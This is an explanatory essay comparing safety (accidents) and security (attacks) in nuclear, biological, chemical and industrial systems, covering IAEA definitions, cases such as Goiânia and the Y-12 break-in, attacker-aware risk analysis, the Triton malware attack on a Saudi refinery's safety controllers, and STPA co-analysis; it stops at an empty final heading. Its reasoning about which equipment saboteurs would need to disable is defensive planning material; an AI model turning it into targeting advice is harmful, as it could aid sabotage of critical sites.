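# Safety and Security: Who Is Responsible for Accidents and Who for Attacks in Nuclear, Biological, Chemical and AI Risk

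## Telling an accident from an attack

Safety is protection against unintended harm from causes such as equipment failure, human error or natural events, while security is protection against deliberate acts such as theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. Nuclear power, biological laboratories, chemical plants and aviation all have separate laws, agencies, professions and methods for each. This division largely determines who must prevent an event, who responds to it and who is held accountable afterwards. It works well enough when the cause is clear, but problems arise when nobody knows the cause, when a measure against one danger makes the other worse, or when an event begins as a fault and then continues like an attack, as a loss of control over an AI system might.

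### The nuclear definitions

The nuclear field has the most developed vocabulary, and most of it comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states set up in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that they stay peaceful. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safety and security glossary defines nuclear safety as the "achievement of proper operating conditions, prevention of accidents and mitigation of accident consequences", which protects workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as the "prevention and detection of, and response to, criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve radioactive material or related sites and activities.

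The safety definition describes a condition in which a plant runs properly and people come to no harm, while the security definition lists three tasks, all directed at human acts. The safety definition refers to intention only through the word "accident", which the same glossary defines as any unintended event, such as an operating error or equipment failure, whose consequences are not negligible. A wider term, "incident", covers both unintended events and unauthorised acts. The IAEA notes that people can cause an incident on purpose, but not an accident.

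The agency also concedes that there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security. In its explanatory note, security covers intentional actions that could harm others, and safety covers the harmful consequences of radiation "whatever the cause". Taken literally, this makes safety the broader category, which includes sabotage. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by the IAEA's group of outside safety experts, gives a simpler version, in which safety aims to prevent accidents and security aims to prevent intentional acts that might harm the plant or lead to the theft of material. Most people in the field use this version.

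Some of the untidiness in the terminology arose because the IAEA, until recently, developed its safety standards and its security guidance separately, so the same word could acquire two meanings. In a safety standard, "detection" means that an instrument has registered radiation, while in security guidance it means finding out that a crime may be under way, perhaps from a tip-off, and then confirming it. The IAEA issued its 2022 glossary as an interim edition because it had yet to reconcile several such terms, most of them on the security side.

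Safeguards, a third category, are checks that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. The possible wrongdoer is therefore the government itself, which in security writes the rules and sends the police. IAEA safety experts point out that seals and cameras installed for safeguards may help reveal a theft, though they are not designed to stop one. Safeguards agreements give the IAEA a legal right to inspect, and it verifies that a state has declared its nuclear material correctly and completely. But in safety and security it mostly advises, and reviews a country's arrangements when the country asks, according to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two IAEA advisory groups.

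Suppose a plant has two kilograms less plutonium than its records show. The discrepancy would look the same whatever the cause. The material may have settled in the pipework, which is a safety matter because enough of it in one place can start a chain reaction. An employee may have carried it out of the plant, which is a security matter. Or a ministry may have moved it to a weapons programme, which is a safeguards matter.

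### Biosafety, biosecurity and the trouble with translation

Biology similarly distinguishes biosafety, which protects laboratory staff, the public and the environment from accidental exposure to biological agents, from laboratory biosecurity, which protects those agents and information about them from theft, misuse or deliberate release. In the 2020 edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) describes biosafety as containment against "unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release". It describes biosecurity as protection, control and accountability to prevent unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion and release. Loss can happen without a wrongdoer, but a mislaid vial still falls under biosecurity because nobody can rule out theft until it is found.

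The word "biosecurity" alone is less reliable than "laboratory biosecurity". Farmers and border officials use it for keeping out pests and diseases. New Zealand's Biosecurity Act of 1993, for example, deals with unwanted organisms such as fruit flies and has little to do with laboratories. Some writers on pandemics use the word for all protection against epidemics, including natural ones, and the British government's 2023 biological security strategy is equally broad. This last sense covers both accidents and attacks, so two people who agree that "biosecurity needs more money" may have quite different spending in mind.

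Many languages have one everyday word for both "safety" and "security", such as *seguridad* in Spanish, *bezopasnost* in Russian and *Sicherheit* in German, so specialists need separate terms. In Spanish, the IAEA distinguishes "technological" from "physical" *seguridad*. German nuclear lawyers use *Sicherheit* for safety and *Sicherung* for security, but German biologists have no such settled pair. *Biosicherheit* can mean either, and the German Ethics Council used it in the title of a 2014 opinion on research that others could misuse.

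French has two words, but different trades use them in opposite ways. In nuclear matters, *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security, at least in the agency's translations. French law, however, uses *sécurité nucléaire* as an umbrella term for *sûreté*, radiation protection and the prevention of malicious acts. In aviation the meanings are reversed, so *sûreté* includes baggage screening and *sécurité* includes the airworthiness of the plane. Readers of a translated rule or treaty therefore need to check how it defines each term.

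### Intent behind the first event

Accidents and attacks differ in what starts the chain of events. For safety, the IAEA's safety experts list natural events such as earthquakes and floods; hardware failures; internal events such as fires, burst pipes and loss of electric power; and human mistakes such as following a procedure wrongly. For security, they list deliberate acts by people who intend to steal or cause damage and to get around any protection in their way.

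Accidents and attacks can cause the same harm, so the harm alone can't distinguish them. A reactor needs electricity to run its cooling pumps after it shuts down. Whether ice brings down the power line or somebody cuts it, the plant loses the same supply, the operators start the same diesel generators, and if those fail, the same fuel overheats. People living downwind would receive the same dose. For this reason, the experts presume that society should accept the same level of risk from either. Much of the protection also works against both, since the concrete that contains radioactive material after an accident also keeps attackers out. But a saboteur may know about the diesel generators and plan for them.

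Two questions remain open in this test, and most disputes about particular cases turn on one of them.

One difficulty in telling an accident from an attack is deciding whose intention counts. For the purpose of reporting events, the IAEA defines an event as any occurrence unintended *by the operator*, and expressly includes "deliberate action on the part of others". An attack therefore counts as an event, just as a burst pipe does. The agency warns its drafters that this definition is essentially the same as the definition of an accident in its safety standards, and that the two sets of terms do not match. Separating accidents from attacks requires looking instead at the intention of whoever started the chain of events.

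The other question is what that person intended. That can mean whether they intended the harm or only whether they intended the act. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose for a decent reason intends the act but may not intend any harm.

### Six difficult cases

Harm caused by gross negligence is an accident if nobody intended it. If an operator skips years of inspections and a pipe bursts, the operator can be blamed without having meant any harm, and safety law regularly punishes such negligence. But negligence can also become a security matter when it gives someone else the chance to do harm. The IAEA gives the example of an authorised person who fails to keep adequate control of radioactive material, so that people with criminal plans can reach it. A state may treat that failure as an unauthorised act with security implications, even though the careless person had no such plans.

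A technician might disable an alarm because it keeps interrupting urgent work. She knows she is breaking a rule but believes the plant is better off for it. This is a safety matter, a human failing for designers to allow for, if the test is whether she intended harm, but it is not an accident if the test is whether she intended the act. The IAEA's table of event types lists unauthorised acts, "malicious and non-malicious" alike, under intentional causes, separately from accidents. The first test seems the better guide to prevention here, because a better alarm or an easier way to report a bad one would have stopped her, while guards at the gate would not.

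An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it to cause harm or to help others do so. The IAEA calls this person an "insider adversary" and uses "insider" for anyone with access who *could* do such a thing, whether or not they have a motive. An insider adversary's act is an attack because it is intentional, but it can look exactly like a colleague's mistake, such as a valve left open or a form not filled in. The IAEA also recognises the "unwitting insider", who does not know that an adversary is exploiting them. An engineer who plugs in an infected memory stick has made an error, but the event is still an attack because the adversary exploiting the engineer intended harm.

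Whether a deliberate break-in is an attack depends on the intruders' purpose. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, where they painted slogans and waited for the guards. A jury convicted them of sabotage and the lesser offence of damaging government property. In 2015 a federal appeals court overturned the sabotage conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the three meant to interfere with national defence, but it upheld the other conviction. The guards could not have known the activists' purpose when the first fence was cut.

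In 1987 two men in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiotherapy device from a disused clinic to sell as scrap metal. It contained caesium-137, and four people died. The men took the device deliberately but did not mean to poison anyone, and the IAEA titled its account *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia*. For a long time the field treated such sources purely as a safety concern. According to IAEA advisory groups, the prevailing view was that strong sources were "self-protected" and that keeping people away from them was enough. That argument works only if thieves know the danger and fear it. The men in Goiânia did not know. Terrorists may know and not care, and the official view changed because of the rise in terrorism.

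The last case is an attack that works by provoking an accident. A saboteur can do this without explosives by cutting a reactor's power and disabling its cooling. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), the agency's edition of a treaty text that states adopted in 2005, covers this route because its definition of sabotage includes deliberate acts that endanger people "directly or indirectly". In its guidance on identifying sabotage targets, the IAEA classes such starting points as initiating events "of malicious origin". The intent makes this an attack, but once it has begun, the event follows a course that safety engineers have studied for decades. It can produce a design basis accident, which is one that a plant must be shown to withstand without unacceptable release. Managing the event therefore requires both the security staff, who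 deal with the cause, and the safety staff, who understand the consequences.

### From "malicious acts" to "unauthorized acts"

The agency's older definition of nuclear security, from a 2005 plan, covered "theft, sabotage, unauthorized access, illegal transfer or other malicious acts". The newer phrase, "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", leaves out malice, so the test is now roughly whether someone had permission rather than whether they meant harm.

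| Case | Was harm intended? | "Malicious acts" | "Criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossly negligent operator | No | Outside | Outside, unless the law makes the neglect a crime or the state decides otherwise |
| Well-meaning rule-breaker | No | Outside | Inside, on a literal reading |
| Insider who helps a thief | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| Protester who enters a site | No | Doubtful | Inside |
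| Thief who does not know the contents | Theft only | Inside | Inside |
| Attacker who provokes an accident | Yes | Inside | Inside |

The change matters most for the rule-breaker and the protester. The protester's classification was unclear before because the old list includes unauthorised access but ends with "other malicious acts", which suggests that every item on it is malicious. The ignorant thief's classification stays the same because the IAEA counts any unauthorised removal of radioactive material as a malicious act, without mentioning what the taker knew.

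Some negligence can count as a security matter, because in the IAEA's wording "intentional" qualifies unauthorised acts but not criminal ones. The agency explains that a "criminal" act is normally one under a state's penal law, while an "unauthorized" act usually falls under administrative or civil law. If a country's penal code makes a sufficiently reckless breach of radiation rules a crime, the breach can therefore be a security matter even if nobody intended it. The agency adds that unauthorised acts with security implications may also be unintentional, "as determined by the State". Neighbouring countries can therefore draw the line between accident and attack differently, and a government can change where it draws it.

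There is a good practical case for the wider wording, because a guard who sees someone climbing a fence cannot know that person's motives and should not have to before raising the alarm. The example of the technician with the noisy alarm counts against it. Plants rely on their staff to report deficiencies, including their own short-cuts, and people report less freely if the report may start a criminal inquiry. The wider wording is therefore better suited to the first minutes of a response than to the later judgement, when investigators have had time to ask what the person was trying to do.

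### What the label changes

The most immediate difference between an accident and an attack is who responds. The operator of a nuclear plant has the same responsibility for both. In an accident, its own staff act first, overseen by a regulator, and outside emergency services join them if radiation may escape. The IAEA's advisory groups observe that a security response *always* involves outside agencies. These may include police, intelligence services, border guards and customs officers. The state also defines in advance the attackers that an operator must be able to defend against, in a description called the design basis threat. After an attack, the facility may become a crime scene. Engineers may want to open a valve, or radiation staff to clean a corridor, while forensic investigators want both left as they are.

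The law also treats accidents and attacks differently. The main nuclear safety conventions, which states agreed after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, cover notification, mutual assistance, plant safety and waste handling. Unlike the safety conventions, the security treaties require states to make certain acts punishable under national law. This duty appears in the amended convention on physical protection, which the IAEA records as in force since May 2016, and in the 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism. The security regime also covers nuclear material that has left regulatory control, so it applies well beyond nuclear plants. When an event is relabelled from an accident to an attack, the person at its centre can go from being a witness whom safety investigators want to speak freely to a suspect with reason to say nothing.

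Safety and security practices differ most over publication. According to the IAEA advisory groups, openness is essential to safety, while the opposite often holds for security, and security regimes typically draw up standards without public consultation. The usual test for secrecy is the possible consequences. In a draft glossary, the IAEA (2020) defines sensitive information as information, including software, whose unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction could compromise nuclear security. It stresses that the possible results of misuse make information sensitive, not someone's decision to protect it. By that test, a drawing of a plant's cooling pipes may be sensitive even if safety engineers made it for a public licensing review. When a pump fails, every operator with the same pump should get an honest account of why, but if someone broke it on purpose, that account may show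 the next person how to do it.

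## Estimating the risk of accidents and of attacks

To decide how much protection a plant needs, safety engineers mainly estimate how often equipment fails and how separate failures might combine, while security planners describe an opponent and ask whether the defences would hold. When a company chooses a site for a reactor, for example, safety analysts estimate how often floods and earthquakes strike there and how severe they get. Security analysts ask whether a nearby railway or an unfriendly border would help an attacker. According to the IAEA's safety experts, security assessments usually omit probabilities because analysts find them difficult to apply to attacks.

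### From failure rates to accident frequencies

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents from records where they can. If operators have tested a type of diesel generator 5,000 times and it has failed to start five times, its failure rate is about one in 1,000 attempts. That rate is a fair guide to future attempts as long as the generators' design, age and upkeep stay much the same. For events with few or no records, such as an earthquake stronger than any in local history, engineers have to rely on models and expert judgement, and their estimates are much less certain.

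A fault tree starts from an outcome that engineers want to avoid and works backwards through its possible causes. If the outcome is a loss of power to a reactor's cooling pumps, the tree might show that the grid connection and both emergency generators must fail. If these failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities to find the probability that all three happen. A single generator might fail because of an empty fuel tank, a flat battery or a jammed valve. Any one of these would stop it, so engineers add their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small.

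An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each protective system according to whether that system works. Some branches end in a safe shutdown and others in damage to the reactor core.

A probabilistic safety assessment combines both kinds of tree to calculate the likelihood that combinations of failures will lead to a serious accident. If a plant loses its grid connection once in ten years, and both generators fail on five in every 100,000 such occasions, it will lose all power about once in 200,000 years. Analysts repeat this calculation for every sequence they can identify and add up the results. The total will be too low if they miss an important sequence. The assessment is often more useful for comparing changes to the plant, such as adding a third generator or fitting a better valve, than for estimating the total risk.

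### Two channels with a shared weakness

Suppose a reactor has two safety channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

In practice, both channels may contain relays from the same faulty batch, or one technician may have set both wrongly. When one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency diesel generators. If 5% of a channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, both will fail together about five times in 100,000 demands (5% of 1/1,000), which is about 50 times the first estimate. A third channel of the same design would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too. Replacing one channel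 with one of a different design might help much more.

Now suppose that technicians adjust both channels from one maintenance computer. An attacker who reaches that computer can disable both at once. The attack's success depends on whether the attacker can get to the computer and whether anyone would notice, not on the failure rate of one in 1,000.

An attacker can also choose the moment, by disabling the channels first and then causing the emergency. In an accident, the channels have to be out of order by chance when an emergency occurs, which is why engineers multiply the probabilities of the two events.

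Duplicate equipment still has some value against attackers. Designers normally ensure that a nuclear plant stays safe even if one set of equipment fails, and the IAEA's safety experts point out that attackers must then hit several targets to cause a release. But that advantage disappears if one computer, cable duct or employee gives access to all of them.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the same difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To detect accidental changes, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public formula. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. A good 32-bit checksum misses random corruption only about once in four billion cases, but that figure doesn't apply to forgery, because a forger can change the message and attach a new checksum that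 matches. To detect forgery, the sender needs a keyed code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key that the sender and receiver share.

### The accident to withstand and the attacker to stop

Regulators consider probabilities, but they also require operators to show that a plant can withstand particular accidents, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe. They do this because failure rates can be wrong and analysts can overlook a sequence of events that could cause an accident. The IAEA's advisory groups explain that the operator derives these accidents, called design basis accidents, and the regulator reviews them. The operator has to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that one of the emergency pumps also fails when the pipe breaks.

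Operators must also consider certain more severe accidents, which the IAEA calls design extension conditions. They may analyse these using realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, but must still keep any radioactive release within set limits.

For attacks, the government sets the standard, partly because it has intelligence that operators do not. Its design basis threat, which takes into account the security situation in the country or region, specifies how many attackers to expect and what weapons, explosives, information and inside help they might have. Governments keep the details secret, but an imaginary example is five people with rifles and explosives, a site plan and one accomplice on the staff.

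The operator then has to show that its defences would stop these people or delay them until armed police arrive. Suppose the attackers would reach the generators 12 minutes after the first alarm and the police would arrive after eight. The defence succeeds with four minutes to spare. If the government adds better cutting tools to the threat the operator must plan for, and the attackers then need six minutes, the defence fails even though nothing at the plant has changed.

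A government that tells operators to prepare for five attackers rather than fifteen has made a judgement about likelihood and cost, even though a design basis threat does not have to state how likely the attack is. The IAEA's advisory groups describe the design basis threat as a basis for judging what residual risk is acceptable. A government's judgement can change much faster than a pump's failure rate, so governments typically give operators guidance on adjusting their defences as the situation changes. An attack beyond the design basis threat, such as one resembling an act of war, may require additional national forces.

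Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other. A plant may be able to cope with a broken pipe, but an attack within the design basis threat could still cause an accident worse than the design basis accident if the defences failed.

Some parts of security can be estimated statistically. A fence alarm has a failure rate like any other equipment, and trials can show how long a door resists a cutting torch. The advisory groups report that probabilistic methods from safety are becoming useful in security, but want more work on them. An attacker's choices are much harder to estimate.

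### When the attacker moves to the weaker site

Suppose a government has two chemical depots to protect, North and South, and expects one attack. An attack has a 60% chance of success at North and a 40% chance at South. A successful attack on either would kill 100 people. The attacker prefers North, so the expected loss is 60 lives.

The government has enough money to reduce the chance of success either to 10% at North or to 30% at both depots.

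| Use of the money | Expected deaths if the attacker still chooses North | Expected deaths if the attacker chooses the weaker site |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 60 | 60 |
| All of it at North | 10 | 40 |
| Shared between the depots | 30 | 30 |

An analyst who treats the probability of an attack on each target as fixed would predict that spending everything at North saves 50 lives. But if the attacker sees the new defences and moves to South, that spending saves only 20. Splitting the money between North and South would then save 30, so the analyst would both overestimate the benefit and choose the wrong option. Flood walls do not have this problem, because a river does not choose where to flood in response to defences.

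If there is no chance that the attacker will notice the new protection, all the money should go to North. On these figures, splitting the money is better once the chance that the attacker will notice and move exceeds two in three. The attacker might also give up after finding North well defended. The new protection would then save more than in either calculation.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

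Much of the argument about estimating attacks concerns the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which the US Department of Homeland Security and its contractors have used to set priorities. Threat is usually the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the resulting loss. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the formula cannot reliably show where to spend money on defence. He objected that it leaves out correlations between the three factors, that the resulting risks cannot be added across targets, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous.

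Multiplying the average chance that an attack succeeds by the average number of people exposed underestimates the expected loss if the two rise together. Suppose a stadium holds a match on half of all days, with open gates and 1,000 people within reach of a bomb, and is locked and empty on the other days. On average, an attack has a 50% chance of success and 500 people are exposed, which gives an expected loss of 250 lives. But the gates are open only when the crowd is there, so an attack on a random day would kill 500 people on average, and an attacker who knows the match schedule could kill 1,000.

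Adding the risks at the two depots can overstate the expected deaths. Separate calculations that assume an attack on each depot would give 60 and 40 expected deaths, or 100 in total, but an attacker with the means for only one attack cannot cause both losses.

Cox recommended a two-level calculation in which the defender first works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the smallest loss after that response. In the depot example, this means dividing the money among the depots. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* applies the idea to national spending and assumes that terrorists will observe any large investment and react to it.

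*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended the use of probabilities after the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment in 2008. The paper points out that intelligence agencies already estimate probabilities, but often express them in words that readers misunderstand. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, while State Department officials had understood something much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues on the estimate what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement that numbers would at least have exposed.

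Ezell and colleagues concede that it is very difficult to get absolute probabilities from experts, but think comparisons are easier. An expert who cannot say how likely a nuclear terrorist attack is in the next ten years may still be able to judge whether a "dirty bomb", made with radioactive material from a hospital, is more likely than an improvised nuclear device. They also accept that attackers adapt, and propose that analysts estimate the risk under present defences and reassess it after each new measure. Because it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a particular defence, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers the old and new estimates side by side.

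*Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) keeps a step for estimating the likelihood of each threat, but the estimate allows for attackers changing their preferences in response to security spending.

Reassessment can account for attackers who respond to defences they have seen, but it works less well for attackers who know the analysts' conclusions or have information that the analysts lack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts ranking five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender is prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker would then choose the third, and the ranking would be wrong because the attacker knew it. Another attacker might adopt whichever attack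 the experts think most likely to succeed, which would make their ranking correct however they had ordered the attacks.

Keeping the analysis secret does not remove the difficulty. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A or B. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it did. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. On a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

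But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Concentrating protection on B would save 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Protecting against both plans would save 576,000, of which 480,000 come from the cases where the attacker uses B (0.6 × 800,000) and 96,000 from those where the attacker tries A and succeeds (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). If the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly, B would remain the attacker's better choice and the conventional advice would be right.

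An attacker's own research can also deter an attack. An attacker who could fully investigate both plans would have a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) of finding that neither would work and making no attack. Brown and Cox infer that defenders may sometimes gain by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. Accident analysis has no equivalent to this kind of deterrence, because a pump failure is not a decision that information can change.

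In a published reply, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know and that "toy examples" do not prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They also cited research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, as evidence that experts predict political events slightly worse than random guessing. This finding is a reason to distrust confident figures, but it concerns political events in general and does not show that experts cannot compare the difficulty of two kinds of bomb.

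Brown and Cox are right about choosing defences, since their examples show that relying on a fixed attack probability can lead to the worse option even when the experts are well calibrated. Ezell and colleagues have the better case on communication, because a number expresses a belief more clearly than a phrase like "serious possibility". The two-level models also depend on uncertain estimates of how likely each attack is to succeed, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can find out. When these are unknown, Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

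The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position between the two. Its committee, which examined six of the department's models and processes at the request of Congress, considered the basic framework sound but its application in many cases "seriously deficient". The committee found that the methods for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which had extensive data and empirical validation, were close to the state of the art. It found none of the other methods adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability.

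The committee advised the department to keep using threat, vulnerability and consequence as the components of risk, while recognising how complex each is for terrorism. The department can follow this advice without multiplying the three as if they were independent, and the committee warned that an intelligent adversary makes them depend on one another. It recommended exploring alternatives to fixed attack probabilities, such as game theory or estimates that change as new evidence arrives.

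The committee also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. Officials therefore cannot rely on a formula to divide a budget between accidents and attacks. The committee was more hopeful about comparing particular steps that reduce several risks, such as helping a site recover faster from a flood or a bomb.

### Choosing the vital areas

Safety analysis is more clearly useful for deciding what guards should protect. A vital area contains equipment, systems or nuclear material whose sabotage could lead to unacceptable radiological consequences. It has an extra layer of detection, access control and delay inside the wider protected area. According to the IAEA's advisory groups, only safety experts can in practice identify the vulnerable equipment in complex nuclear systems before detailed design begins. Security experts then use this information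 to determine the vital areas and choose protection that matches the design basis threat.

Analysts can start with a fault tree, which lists the combinations of failures that would cause an accident. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if both pumps fail, or if the grid connection and both generators fail. Attackers would have to cause every failure in one of these combinations, so guards need to protect at least one item in each. Guards cannot watch many kilometres of power line, so planners assume that attackers can cut it. Protecting one pump and one generator, along with the cables, fuel and controls they depend on, would then be enough to keep the reactor cool. If a single maintenance computer can disable both pumps, attackers need only compromise that computer, so it needs protection too.

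The IAEA's safety experts recommend that safety and security specialists work together to identify the minimum set of equipment to protect in this way. A small set lets an operator concentrate its guards but leaves less margin if the analysts have missed a connection.

The analysts cannot reuse the probabilities from a safety assessment unchanged. The assessment may have left out combinations of failures that would almost never occur by chance, such as four valves in separate rooms failing at once, but that a team with explosives might be able to cause. The analysts also need to reconsider water tanks and thick pipes, which rarely fail by themselves but which people can break on purpose.

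A paper in the National Academies' *Countering Urban Terrorism in Russia and the United States* (2006) proposes adding terrorist attacks to the event trees for critical sites. It assumes that an emergency follows similar laws whether terrorists or an industrial failure started it. This assumption is reasonable for the physical process but less reliable for the sequence of failures, because attackers can cause several failures at once and then prevent repairs. The paper acknowledges that attacks substantially change the scenarios.

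The IAEA's safety experts advise operators to protect the detailed results of probabilistic safety assessments if they reveal a way to cause significant damage, because an attacker could also use them.

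## Analysing safety and security together in engineering

Engineers designed most industrial control systems as isolated equipment, so an intruder had to enter the plant to tamper with a safety controller. Safety engineers could study how the equipment might fail and leave intruders to the guards. Operators have since connected much of this equipment to other networks to monitor and maintain it remotely. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber‐physical systems* that engineers generally considered security only after these systems had gone online. Co-analysis, the study of a system's safety and security risks in one procedure, is meant to catch dangers that separate analyses miss.

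### The attack on Petro Rabigh's safety controllers

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. One computer system runs the process, and a separate set of Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous.

In June 2017 a Triconex unit shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. According to a 2019 account by the energy news service E&E News, Schneider's product specialists treated the unit as faulty, tested it on site and took it to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August two emergency shutdown systems took part of the plant offline again, although control room staff could see nothing wrong.

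This time engineers looked beyond the controllers and found unusual traffic between the office network and the workstations that operate the plant. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5% of the company. At first nobody could rule out a malicious insider. The team then found the software that researchers now call Triton or Trisis, which had infected at least six safety controllers. Petro Rabigh hired Mandiant, a subsidiary of the American security company FireEye, to investigate, while Schneider ran its own inquiry. The plant stayed shut down for more than a week.

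FireEye said in 2018 that it had "high confidence" in a link to a research institute in Moscow, but no specific evidence that the institute had built the software. In 2022, after an FBI investigation, American prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of the institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment, which alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal, and that the software caused a fault that led to both shutdowns.

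Disabling a safety controller can lead to an explosion when combined with a second attack on the process, but it does not cause one by itself. Safety systems do not directly control the process, so a plant that is running correctly will continue to do so without them, according to an American government analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. At Petro Rabigh, the investigators concluded that the intruders had also reached the control system, so they might have been able to carry out both attacks.

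The first investigation also shows the drawback of analysing safety and security separately. The specialists who came in June looked for a defect in a device, and analysts now regard their visit as a missed chance to find the intruders two months earlier. Security reviewers who examined only the office network could have made the opposite mistake, treating the intrusion as a threat to company data and overlooking the safety controllers.

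### Four relations between requirements

Much of the literature uses four relations between safety and security requirements that the French engineer Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès described in 2010. Later authors usually take them from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015).

The first is conditional dependency, in which a system can meet one requirement only if it meets the other. Petro Rabigh could rely on its safety controllers only as long as nobody had altered them.

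In mutual reinforcement, a measure taken for safety also serves security, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues give the example of fire protection in a data centre, which protects the building and prevents data loss. They also mention a ban on portable storage devices, which keeps out intruders' software and prevents physical failures that corrupted data might cause.

Antagonism, or conflict, means that meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević point out in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses* that encrypting a message delays it. Suppose a braking command must arrive within 10 milliseconds and currently takes 8. If encryption adds 3, the command is better protected but arrives too late.

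Two requirements are independent if neither affects the other. An explosion-proof casing around a motor, for example, does not affect who can read the plant's production records.

These relations depend on the design. For example, a faster processor that encrypts the braking command in one millisecond would remove the conflict. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) observes that reinforcement also need not be mutual. A lock that keeps intruders away from a switch also stops staff from pressing it by accident, but a plastic cover that prevents accidental presses will not stop an intruder.

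### A boat analysed for accidents

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues. It is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts therefore look not only for parts that might break but also for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to harm in particular circumstances.

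Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, used the method on Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. They first listed the losses they wanted to avoid, including collision, fire, sinking, and the loss of cargo or information. They then identified the hazards that could lead to these losses and the constraints that would prevent them. For instance, a boat too close to another vessel to stop in time is in a hazardous state, so one constraint might be to keep a minimum distance.

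Next, the analysts drew the control structure, a diagram of which components send commands to which others and what feedback comes back. They examined four control actions: setting the boat's position, its speed and its course, and controlling access to its systems. For each one, they considered when it would be unsafe to give the command, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to give it with too large or too small a value. For a command to slow down, the results might look like this:

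| Problem with the command | Circumstances in which it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The boat is heading for another vessel |
| Someone gives it unnecessarily | The boat needs its speed to steer in a strong current |
| It arrives too late | The remaining distance is too short to stop |
| It reduces the speed too little | The boat slows down but still hits the vessel |

Suppose the boat is moving at two metres per second, needs six metres to stop, and is ten metres from a stationary vessel. It has four metres to spare, so a command that arrives more than two seconds late leads to a collision.

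The final step is to look for causes. The late command might have an accidental cause, such as an overloaded computer, a weak radio signal or a faulty sensor that overstates the distance. Engineers can then change the design to prevent the delay or to make it harmless.

### What the security pass adds

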